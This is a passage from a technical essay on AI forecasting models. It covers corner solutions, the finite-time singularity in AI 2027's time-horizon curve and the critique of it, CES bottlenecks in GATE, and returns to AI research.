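2. **Read the shadow prices.** A shadow price is the improvement in the objective from loosening a limit by one unit. With coal at 50, nuclear at 51 and a limit of 60 units on coal, one more unit of coal would save 1, so the shadow price is 1. For a technology that the plan leaves out, a similar figure, the reduced cost, shows how much cheaper it would have to become to enter the plan. Compare that with the uncertainty. A gap of 2% means little when nobody knows future costs to within 20%. Linear programming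 software usually reports both numbers. For a gradient solver, force the choice slightly away from its limit, solve again and measure the loss. In GATE, that loss is in units of welfare, and dividing it by the value of an extra dollar of consumption turns it into money.

3. **Change the costs by less than their uncertainty.** Try 1%, 5% and 10% in each direction. A headline that moves smoothly is probably interior. One that doesn't move at all may be sitting on a limit, and one that jumps may have switched corners or moved to a different peak.

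4. **Map the near-optimal plans.** Choose an acceptable loss, then find the smallest and the largest value of the headline that stays within it. The household that should save 50 sacks can save anything from 43 to 57 and lose no more than if it gave up 1% of its grain in both periods. For GATE, the equivalent is to find the lowest and highest AI investment in 2025 that leave people no worse off than a 1% cut in consumption every year. A range of $20 trillion to $30 trillion would support the headline, while a range of $2 trillion to $40 trillion would make it almost meaningless. GATE is not linear, so there may be gaps in the range, and it is worth testing some values in the middle.

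5. **Put back the missing curve.** Replace a constant cost with a rising one, or perfect substitutes with close ones, and see whether the corner survives. This is better than adding a growth limit, which can hide the corner while setting the answer itself.

### Corners worth keeping

Some corner solutions are correct. If nuclear power costs 90 a unit and coal 50, the cheapest plan has no nuclear power even when each extra unit of coal costs 0.1 more than the last, because the hundredth unit of coal still costs only about 60. The gap is much larger than the likely error in either cost. Forcing some nuclear power into the plan to make it look balanced would create an artifact.

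A limit can also be part of the question being studied. Neumann and Brown's zero-emission plans contain no electricity from natural gas because the aim was to find out what such a system would need. Other limits describe physical facts, as Häfele and Rogner argued about ports and coal mines. Modellers should keep both kinds of limit, give the evidence for them, and say when one determines the main result.

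GATE's removal of people from automated tasks passes this test for tasks that AI does very cheaply. Nobody now earns a living by adding up columns of figures by hand, for example. The fall in training to zero fails the test because it depends on the assumption that AI has nothing left to learn once it can do everything people do.

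## Growth curves that reach infinity at a fixed date

The standard growth equation, $\dot{A} = kA^{r}$, reaches infinity at a finite, calculable date whenever $r$ is above 1. That date is called a finite-time singularity.

The infinity rarely appears in a model's output, because most simulations stop before reaching it or skip past it between time steps. Readers see only a date for some ordinary milestone, which may be early mainly because the curve reaches infinity soon afterward.

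### The AI 2027 curve

*AI 2027* (2025) describes a future in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues thought that was the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines forecast, published alongside it, estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

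The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends METR's measured trend in AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic used an 80% success rate and a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and gave equal weight to two curves. On the exponential curve, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. On the "superexponential" curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

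The shrinking doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on. The time needed for $n$ of them is

$$t_n = 4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 45\,(1 - 0.9^{n})$$

However large $n$ gets, $t_n$ stays below 45 months, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into 45 months. Turned around to give the horizon $H$ after $t$ months, the rule becomes

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58}$$

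where $H_0$ is the starting horizon and −6.58 is ln 2 / ln 0.9. This is also a solution of the standard growth equation, with $r$ at about 1.15. The two curves look alike for a year and then separate:

| Months from the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Doubling every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 5 working years | 64 hours |
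| 42 | 6,800 working years | 160 hours |
| 45 | infinite | 256 hours |

The full simulation also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, which brought the dates forward on both curves.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The equation for $H$ comes from *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist under the pen name titotal. Lifland and Jurkovic had described their curve only in words. The curve reaches infinity at $T_0/\alpha$, where $T_0$ is the first doubling time and $\alpha$ is the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. Neither the starting horizon nor the goal affects that date.

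The starting horizon can therefore be absurd. Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, a gap of about 36 doublings. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months, or 250 working hours, and Lifland thought it would need 10 years. Without any speed-up from AI research, the waiting times are:

| Start | Goal | Each doubling 10% shorter | Doubling every 4.5 months |
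|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 250 hours | 44.6 months | 206 months |

The worse start adds another 161 months on the exponential curve and about 15 on the superexponential curve. A Reddit user ran the forecast's code with the 15-nanosecond start, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because more than half of the runs did not use shrinking doubling times.

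The AI Futures Project replied in full in December 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. If doublings get faster as AI improves, a 15-nanosecond horizon should take far longer to double than a 15-minute one. A lower starting horizon should therefore come with a longer first doubling, which shifts the whole curve to the right. Applying the 10% rule backwards through 36 doublings gives a first doubling of about 16 years, and the curve then takes 163 years to reach infinity.

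This is a good answer to the charge of absurdity, but the date still depends on only two numbers, and small changes in either move it a long way. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the shrinkage has this effect:

| Shrinkage per doubling | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|
| 15% | 30 months |
| 10% | 45 months |
| 8% | 56 months |
| 5% | 90 months |
| 1% | 450 months |

The first version of the forecast allowed for uncertainty in the doubling time but fixed the shrinkage at 10%. (A graph on the AI 2027 website used 15% and did not come from the forecast's code.) The current doubling time is also uncertain. According to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), METR's horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically but about every 135 days in 2025. With 10% shrinkage, the curve reaches infinity in 69 months at the slower rate and 44 months at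 the faster one.

### The case for an infinite horizon

A time horizon, unlike a population, can be infinite, because METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person takes to do it. If an AI could succeed at 80% or more of tasks of every length, from a minute to a century, its 80% horizon would be infinite even though its abilities were finite. The METR researchers who introduced the measure made this point. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, the trend must at some stage grow faster than an exponential.

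titotal rejected this argument, because an infinite horizon taken literally would mean a task that takes a person forever. The AI Futures Project replied that the AI only has to match people at the tasks people can do. I​t still saw some chance that the horizon of even a superhuman AI would be very long but finite.

The definition supports an upward bend somewhere, but gives no reason to think that the bend has already begun at a horizon of 15 minutes or that it amounts to 10% per doubling. The horizon could double at a steady pace for years and shoot up only when AI is about to overtake experts. The AI Futures Project considers such a sudden change possible but unlikely.

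Its other argument is that later doublings should need less progress because they depend on different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, and there is a great deal of that to learn. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, which are much the same for every long project. titotal thought that for current AI, later doublings were at least as likely to need more progress, because it learns from examples, and there are many tutorials for short tasks but few examples of year-long projects. Neither side had measurements of how much harder a longer task is for an AI.

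The 10% was a rough choice. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland told Daniel Filan that he had set the number because it seemed "roughly reasonable". For the next model, he first estimated how hard different jumps in time horizon would be, then worked out what his estimates implied. Comparing a jump from 1 to 4 hours with one from 1 to 4 weeks implied shrinkage of about 7% per doubling, while comparing 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years implied about 30%. He therefore judged that the shrinkage is not constant, and that the curve is too steep at short horizons compared with long ones. He tried other functions but found none that was better and about as simple, so he kept the curve with 8% shrinkage.

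Lifland describes the curve's exact shape as a modelling convenience, but he does believe that the horizon will go to infinity. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data with a curve that reaches infinity in 2045. Lifland thought such dependence on intuition was unavoidable until forecasters agreed on a trend and on how to extend it.

### Curves that agree about the past

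To show how little the data could settle, titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The first was the superexponential curve, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later doubling 8.4% shorter, so it reaches infinity 4.6 years after the start. The second, which titotal named "quadexp", has steadily accelerating growth but always stays finite. The two curves fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the superexponential gives an infinite horizon and quadexp gives a horizon of a few months.

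The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the past data, and said this part of the critique would have suited its own blog.

More data did not settle the matter. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis that includes newer AI systems, compares four shapes of growth. They fit about equally well, and these are the average dates at which each reaches two horizons at a 50% success rate:

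| Shape of growth | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Without the levelling-off curve, the dates differ by 10 months for a one-month horizon and by 31 months for a 125-year horizon. Their ranges overlap, partly because the data are noisy. For the 125-year horizon, the exponential curve gives a range of June 2031 to October 2033, and the quadratic curve gives July 2028 to March 2032.

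The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It started with a range of plausible dates, and METR's data hardly narrowed or moved that range. The measurements contained essentially no information about when, or whether, the horizon becomes infinite, so any such date has to come from the forecaster's assumptions.

### What the AI Futures Model changed

The June critique led to corrections. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500, withdrew one of its arguments for the curve and fixed a programming mistake that had made the median date nine months too early. Together, the fixes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median for Lifland's parameter values from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. But the project kept the curve and decided that its original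 45% weight had been too low. Lifland now gives faster-than-exponential growth a 90% weight.

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the forecast in December 2025, is a simulation in three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", or skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI keeps improving itself until it approaches an assumed limit of intelligence.

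The first stage extrapolates the horizon as a function of effective compute instead of time. If the next doubling needs $\tau$ orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, and each later doubling needs $d$ times as many as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after $\tau/(1-d)$ orders of magnitude. With the median $d$ of 0.92, that is 12.5 times what the next doubling needs. The date when this happens depends on how fast effective compute grows. In the model, growth slows as investment, chip production and hiring run into limits, and speeds up as AI takes over research.

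The third stage can have a singularity of its own. As Lifland explained to AXRP, better software gives AI better research taste, which increases research effort. Effort builds up into a research stock, $R$, and the stock improves software efficiency, $S$:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} \propto S^{m}, \qquad S \propto R^{1/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} \propto R^{m/\beta}$$

Here $m$ is the number of orders of magnitude of research effort gained from one order of magnitude of software efficiency, and $\beta$ is the number of orders of magnitude of research stock needed to gain another order of magnitude of software efficiency. This is the standard growth equation with $r = m/\beta$, so it has a singularity if $m$ is greater than $\beta$. With Lifland's median values there is no singularity, and each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations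 the doublings get shorter, and the assumed limit of intelligence stops them.

With Lifland's median values, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller research speedup from AI before coding is fully automated. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled the speed of research would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. New parameter values, mostly for the time-horizon trend, account for the remaining year.

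The shape of the curve matters about as much as all those changes together. When Kokotajlo replaced the curve with an exponential and kept his other parameters, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved back five years, to 2034. An exponential with the faster recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

The project has since tried to depend less on the curve. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including strong disagreement about how far the trend outgrows an exponential. They added two other ways to date the Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift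 of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

All three methods gave similar dates. This supports the forecast better than the original curve did, because an exponential never reaches infinity at a fixed date, so the forecast can't be early for that reason. But the same people chose the parameters for every method, so the agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be.

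A forecast date can turn out to be right even if the curve that first produced it had little support. By November 2026 the forecasts had moved again. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

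### What code does at a singularity

The assumed limit of intelligence keeps the AI Futures Model's numbers finite. A program without such a limit can produce a finite number anyway, and the number will be meaningless. Take the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2, \qquad x(0) = 1$$

Its exact solution is $x = 1/(1-t)$, which is infinite at $t = 1$. Euler's method gives these values at $t = 1$:

| Steps between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ | Value at $t = 1$ |
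|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 193 |
| Exact | infinite |

The computed value keeps growing as the steps get shorter, and a single run doesn't reveal the problem. The program that takes steps of 0.1 can even continue past the singularity and print 58 for $t = 1.3$, where the formula gives −3.3, and neither number is meaningful. When titotal put 2030 into the AI 2027 formula, the time horizon came out as a complex number with a negative real part.

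AI 2027's code avoided this trouble. It first summed the shrinking doublings to calculate how much progress the goal required, then moved forward one day at a time until it had made that much progress. Since the goal was finite, the program never reached the point where the curve becomes infinite. Shorter steps would have changed the answer very little, so a modeller who checked only by shortening the steps would have found nothing wrong.

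### World population and world output

The 1960 population curve of von Foerster, Mora and Amiot has now run out of time. Their equation for world population, $N$, in the year $t$ was

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

When the denominator reached zero, in November 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
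| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For forty years after publication, the equation's predictions at these dates were within about 11% of the real population, which in 1980 was higher than predicted. The feedback behind the curve was also plausible, since more people had more ideas and grew more food, which allowed more people to live. But families had fewer children as they grew richer, a change that an equation fitted to earlier centuries could not include. Population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%.

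*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits a similar equation to estimates of world output going back 12,000 years. It adds random shocks, so the model gives a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. Roodman didn't expect infinite output. He took the result as a sign that the equation leaves something out, such as limited natural resources, and that steady growth is not guaranteed. His fit is useful evidence that growth has sped up over thousands of years, but most of that acceleration happened before 1970, and world growth has since slowed.

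### When a singular curve is good enough

A curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date can still approximate growth well until it nears that date, as the population equation did until about 2000. titotal accepted this defence in principle and noted that Lifland and Jurkovic stopped using the curve once the horizon reached their goal.

Whether the defence works depends on how close the goal is to the infinity. One way to find out is to build a second curve that starts with the same growth rate and the same acceleration but never becomes infinite. For AI 2027's numbers, that means making the number of doublings after $t$ months equal to $0.211t + 0.00234t^2$. From a start of 15 minutes, the two curves reach various goals as follows:

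| Goal | Curve with a singularity | Curve without one |
|---|---|---|
| 250 hours | 29 months | 34 months |
| 10 years | 37 months | 50 months |
| 1,000 years | 41 months | 64 months |
| Infinite | 45 months | never |

For Jurkovic's goal of 250 hours, the shape of the curve shifts the forecast by five months, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. For Lifland's goal of 10 years, it shifts the forecast by more than a year. The singular curve becomes hard to believe near the end, when the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 years in about five weeks, less time than companies usually need to train a large new model.

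### Checking for a singularity

1. Calculate the date of the infinity by hand. For shrinking doublings it is $T_0/\alpha$. For the standard growth equation it is

$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{k\,(r-1)\,A_0^{\,r-1}}$$

   where $A_0$ is the starting value. In the earlier example with $A_0 = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, the infinity comes after 10 years if $r$ is 1.2 and after 20 if $r$ is 1.1. In a model with several linked equations, reduce the loop to one equation first, as with $m/\beta$ above. If the headline date comes shortly before the infinity, the infinity probably explains it.

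2. Change the starting value absurdly and leave everything else alone. If a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds hardly moves the date, the measured horizon is doing almost no work. Then repeat the test with the growth rate adjusted to match the new start. The standard growth equation makes that adjustment automatically. With $r$ at 1.2, a starting value a billion times smaller makes the wait about 63 times longer.

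3. Refit with a rival curve that has the same number of adjustable parameters and never becomes infinite. If both fit the data about equally well, report both dates. A preference for one of them then needs an argument from outside the data, and that argument should be in the write-up.

4. Shorten the time step tenfold and look at the value on one fixed date. A value that keeps growing with every refinement is a warning that the model has already passed a singularity. A solver that chooses its own step length will often take ever smaller steps and then stop with an error, which is more useful than a finite number.

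5. Look for ceilings in the code. A limit on intelligence, output or computing power may be realistic, but when a singularity drives the growth, the model's final level is whatever limit the modeller typed in. Double the limit and see whether the headline changes. If it is a date on the way up, it should barely move, and if it is a level, it may double too.

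## Assumptions chosen to keep a model solvable

Lifland kept a curve that reaches infinity because he found no better curve that was about as simple. Integrated AI forecasting models contain many similar choices about how tasks combine, what returns research has and who decides what to invest. These choices can determine a model's main conclusion before any solver runs, and some of them make the forecast too cautious.

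### The ceiling on partial automation

Besides being compact, the CES function gives a formula for the most that partial automation can achieve. Number the tasks from 0 to 1 and let $T_i$ be the work done on task $i$. Total effective labour is

$$T = \left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

With $L$ workers spread evenly, every $T_i$ equals $L$, and so does $T$. Now suppose AI does a share $f$ of the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts. When ρ is negative, those tasks drop out of the sum, and the workers move to the rest, which now have $L/(1-f)$ people each:

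$$T = \left[(1-f)\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} = L\,(1-f)^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

This ceiling on effective labour is the one behind the earlier hand estimate of GATE's growth. As a multiple of the starting level, it is:

| ρ | 30% of tasks automated | 50% automated | 90% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 8.5 | 64 | 1,000,000 |
| −0.5 (Davidson's best guess) | 2.9 | 8 | 1,000 |
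| −0.65 (GATE's default) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 345 |
| −2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 32 |
| −5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 16 |

At ρ = 0, the Cobb–Douglas case, output has no ceiling. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) uses this form to study how a late start with AI would affect poor countries. The tasks still count as complements, because skipping any one of them leaves no output. But if AI did 10,000 times more work on half the tasks, total output would rise a hundredfold, and it would keep rising with more AI.

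The formula also assumes that workers move to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. If they stay idle instead, the ceiling is multiplied by $1-f$, so at 50% automation GATE's falls from 5.8 to 2.9. GATE lets users choose between free movement, which is the default, and no movement. Epoch AI left out partial movement because the solver would then have to solve for workers' moves and AI investment together.

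For every negative ρ, the ceiling goes to infinity as $f$ approaches 1. A very negative ρ therefore delays a boom but doesn't prevent one, as long as AI eventually does everything. This is probably why Potlogea and Ho found that much tighter bottlenecks usually failed to stop GATE's growth from taking off. If 3% of tasks always need a person instead, effective labour could still rise about 7,000-fold with GATE's ρ, and about 190-fold with a ρ of −2.

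### Evidence on ρ

GATE's default ρ of −0.65 comes from a survey that put σ, the economy-wide elasticity of substitution, between 0.45 and 0.87 in the long run. Epoch AI converted both ends of that range to ρ and took the midpoint. By its own formula the midpoint is −0.69, slightly lower than the default. Averaging the two values of σ first would have given −0.52. At 50% automation, the two ends of the range imply ceilings of 3.5 and about 200.

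The survey measured how easily capital replaces labour, but GATE requires a value for how easily one task makes up for another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain why the survey's estimate is too high for that purpose. When wages rise, firms shift some tasks from workers to machines. This makes capital look like a good substitute for labour even if every task remains essential, so the economy-wide estimate is an upper bound on σ between tasks. They set σ at 0.3 (ρ = −2.3), which lowers the ceiling at 50% automation from GATE's 5.8 to 2.7.

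They also point to what American businesses pay for computers. Chips now have about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share of income should have grown enormously. Instead, it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0%. This is good evidence that computers have been complements so far, but weaker evidence about AI systems that could do most of a person's job.

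Jones and Tonetti call the hard-to-automate tasks "weak links", and their arithmetic shows how much σ matters. Suppose machines did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. If $s$ is that third, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Output would rise by less than 20% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if σ is 0.5, and it would more than triple if σ is 0.75. The calculation holds the input to every other task fixed, so people released from cognitive work contribute nothing elsewhere, which lowers the estimated gain.

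Weak links do not determine the speed of growth by themselves. Jones and Tonetti also built a growth model in which automation helps produce new ideas, and ran it with two sets of numbers, both with a σ of 0.3. In one, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people, and growth is close to 10% a year by 2040.

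Holding σ or ρ constant is also a convenience, and Golub criticized GATE for it. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) makes a related objection to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which new ideas improve machines at every task by a common rule. Real companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks holding up production, which would ease the bottleneck faster.

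### Can computing power replace researchers?

The same question arises inside AI laboratories, where computing power for experiments may be the scarce input. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 with one equation and about zero with another because the equations measure that computing power differently.

The estimates of σ come from how laboratories responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and laboratories used far more of it per employee. One equation uses computation as the input, so it treats this change as a large switch to the cheaper input, which makes σ large. The other equation counts how many experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing,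 which suggests that they could not do without the experiments.

The data for the second equation are especially poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed a fixed ratio between computing power for research and for training, so the number of large experiments per laboratory never changes in their data. They warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. The estimate from the first equation is also uncertain. They describe their robustness checks as giving similar results, but when they used a different measure of computing prices, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, about one standard error below 1.

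That matters because, in Whitfill and Wu's analysis, the conditions for runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips change when σ crosses 1. Above 1, runaway progress is possible provided that ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. Below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so runaway progress would require each improvement in software to make the next one easier to find. If that were true, human researchers could set off runaway progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

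The sharp threshold at σ = 1 is partly a product of the CES form. With equal weights on labour and computing power, a σ of 0.61 caps research effort at 2.9 times its starting level, but a σ of 0.89 caps it at about 270 times. With the higher cap, a laboratory might run for years before the cap made much difference. The height of the cap is therefore more useful to know than whether the estimate of σ is above or below 1.

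### Returns to research

A second threshold at 1 concerns how much progress a given amount of research buys. A common equation for the growth rate of software efficiency, $S$, is

$$g_S = \theta\,E^{\lambda}S^{-\phi}$$

Here $E$ is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. The returns to research are $r = \lambda/\phi$. If people do the research and double their effort, software efficiency eventually doubles $r$ times.

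*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the feedback that AI adds, in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. In the simplest version, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. $E$ is therefore proportional to $S$, and the growth rate is proportional to $S^{\lambda-\phi}$. Setting λ = $r$ and φ = 1 makes the growth rate proportional to $S^{r-1}$. This is the standard growth equation, in which $S$ reaches infinity at a fixed date when $r$ is above 1.

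Suppose software efficiency is initially growing fast enough to double in a year. Ten doublings make it about a thousand times higher:

| Returns to research, $r$ | Growth rate after ten doublings, as a multiple of the first | Years to complete ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1/45 | 116 |
| 0.9 | 1/2 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2.52 | 38,000 | 0.95 |

Progress speeds up when $r$ is 1.1 and slows down when it is 0.9, but a thousandfold improvement takes only twice as long in the second case. Real software may run out of possible improvements before the difference grows much larger. The spread between the top and bottom rows is a far bigger problem.

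Those rows give the 95% interval from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which has a central estimate of 1.07. The underlying estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient differ about tenfold. GATE's appendix cites a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues that found returns of about 1.25 for software in several fields, including computer vision and chess. Whitfill and Wu call that evidence imperfect and mixed. None of these sources is enough to tell with any confidence whether returns to AI research are above or below 1.

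For chips, the estimates are far from the threshold. Davidson put the returns to hardware research at about 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, using data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. But a better chip design helps only after someone manufactures the chips, so the hardware loop runs more slowly than the software loop.

Davidson's takeoff model includes both loops, and its CES functions put a bottleneck in each. With his ρ of −0.5, the ceiling formula limits a research field that has automated half its tasks to eight times its original effective labour. Progress then depends on how fast research effort grows compared with the difficulty of finding new ideas, and on how quickly AI becomes able to do the tasks that still need people.

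*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* turns those races into two separate conditions. Efficiency means more research per unit of computing power, and capability means a larger share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency alone eventually runs into the ceiling. Capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks. Runaway progress requires the returns on both to exceed 1:

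$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

Here β is the difficulty of finding new ideas, written φ above. The exponents η and μ measure how fast better technology raises efficiency and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The estimate for capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and both conditions hold in 49% of simulated cases. These results use a σ of 0.61, almost exactly GATE's value. If σ were Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 and nothing else changed, the capability estimate would fall to about 1.9, still above 1.

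This separation removes a convenience found in many earlier models, which measure all research effort in one unit. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than one of the field's best scientists, and enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. That makes progress look too easy. But the paper has conveniences of its own, such as leaving out the computing power that experiments need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists that computing power among several bottlenecks that could weaken the loop, along with human labour and computing power for training.

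### Where GATE is too cautious and where it is too bold

GATE's documents give two different figures for the returns to software research, 1.25 and 0.44, and the appendix to *GATE* explains the difference. Epoch AI began with a λ of 0.4 for research labour and chose φ to give returns of 1.25. It then multiplied λ by 0.35, because research labour grows less than proportionally with spending, but left φ unchanged. So 1.25 is the return to researchers' effort and 0.44 is the return to research spending. The second figure is the relevant one in GATE, where AI systems never do AI research themselves and better software instead makes the world richer, which increases research spending.

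This rules out most of the feedback in Davidson's model. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE cannot produce the usual kind of runaway software progress, because software could improve that fast only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000% a year.

GATE also holds productivity outside AI constant, partly to keep the computation manageable. Another reason is that if AI could speed up research in general, growth could become fast enough to make future consumption unbounded, which is hard to handle in a model that adds up people's satisfaction. If satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, infinite consumption gives infinite satisfaction, and the planner cannot rank two plans that both reach it. At GATE's default η of 1.45, satisfaction has an upper limit, so the sum would stay finite, but the solver would still have to follow output towards infinity.

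Adding ordinary progress back into GATE would change little. According to Jones and Tonetti, productivity in American business has grown by about 1.2% a year since 1950, so the omission lowers GATE's growth by one or two percentage points a year. The more important omission is any effect of AI on medicine, materials or energy research.

Another shortcut may push GATE's results up. GATE has a single planner, so Epoch AI did not have to model how AI companies compete, but the planner counts benefits that no company could collect. In the review that Epoch AI published, Golub noted that a market with complete contracts would reach the planner's solution, apart from research spillovers. He also thought that companies racing for a dominant position might invest more than is good for society, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. The model also produces no wages, prices or interest rates to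 compare with real ones, because it uses a planner.

By default, the planner knows the whole future. Users can make it uncertain, for example by having it assign a 50% chance to AI never doing more than 30% of tasks. But in every simulation with this option, the true path still leads to full automation, and the planner learns this once AI passes the point where the pessimistic path would have stopped. The option can therefore delay the boom, but it can't represent a world where the pessimistic path is the true one.

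GATE also puts all tasks in one fixed order, from easiest to hardest for AI. The planner can choose when to automate the next task but not which one. Because every task has the same weight in output, the planner would gain nothing from automating a hard one early. If some tasks held up production more than others, as Coey suggests, the order would matter and GATE's forecasts would be too conservative. They would be too aggressive if physical tasks needed robots that take years to build.

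Epoch AI added options to GATE for three of the bold assumptions. With research spillovers, investor doubt and no movement of workers all switched on, Potlogea and Ho still found growth of 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. GATE has no matching options for AI that does research or for progress outside AI, so the existing options can only lower its forecasts.

### Starting from what companies spend

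GATE's planner works out how much investment would be worthwhile if AI developed as assumed. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work backwards from companies' current investment to how productive those companies must expect AI to be.

Wachter and Wachter added up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022. The companies forecast about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. In the simple version of their model, the best amount of AI capital is proportional to AI's productivity, so if companies want more capital, their expected productivity must have risen by the same factor. They calculate that factor to be about 2.7.

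As a rough calculation, suppose 30% of AI capital wears out each year, as in GATE, and $155 billion was just enough to replace it. Spending seven times as much for one year would make the stock 0.7 + 7 × 0.3 = 2.8 times as large.

This jump alone adds about 5 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of two years. In the most extreme scenario, the extra growth is 58 points according to the abstract but about 40 according to the introduction. Even the 5-point figure is several times larger than Acemoglu's estimate, and all of these figures imply annual growth far below GATE's 23% in a single year.

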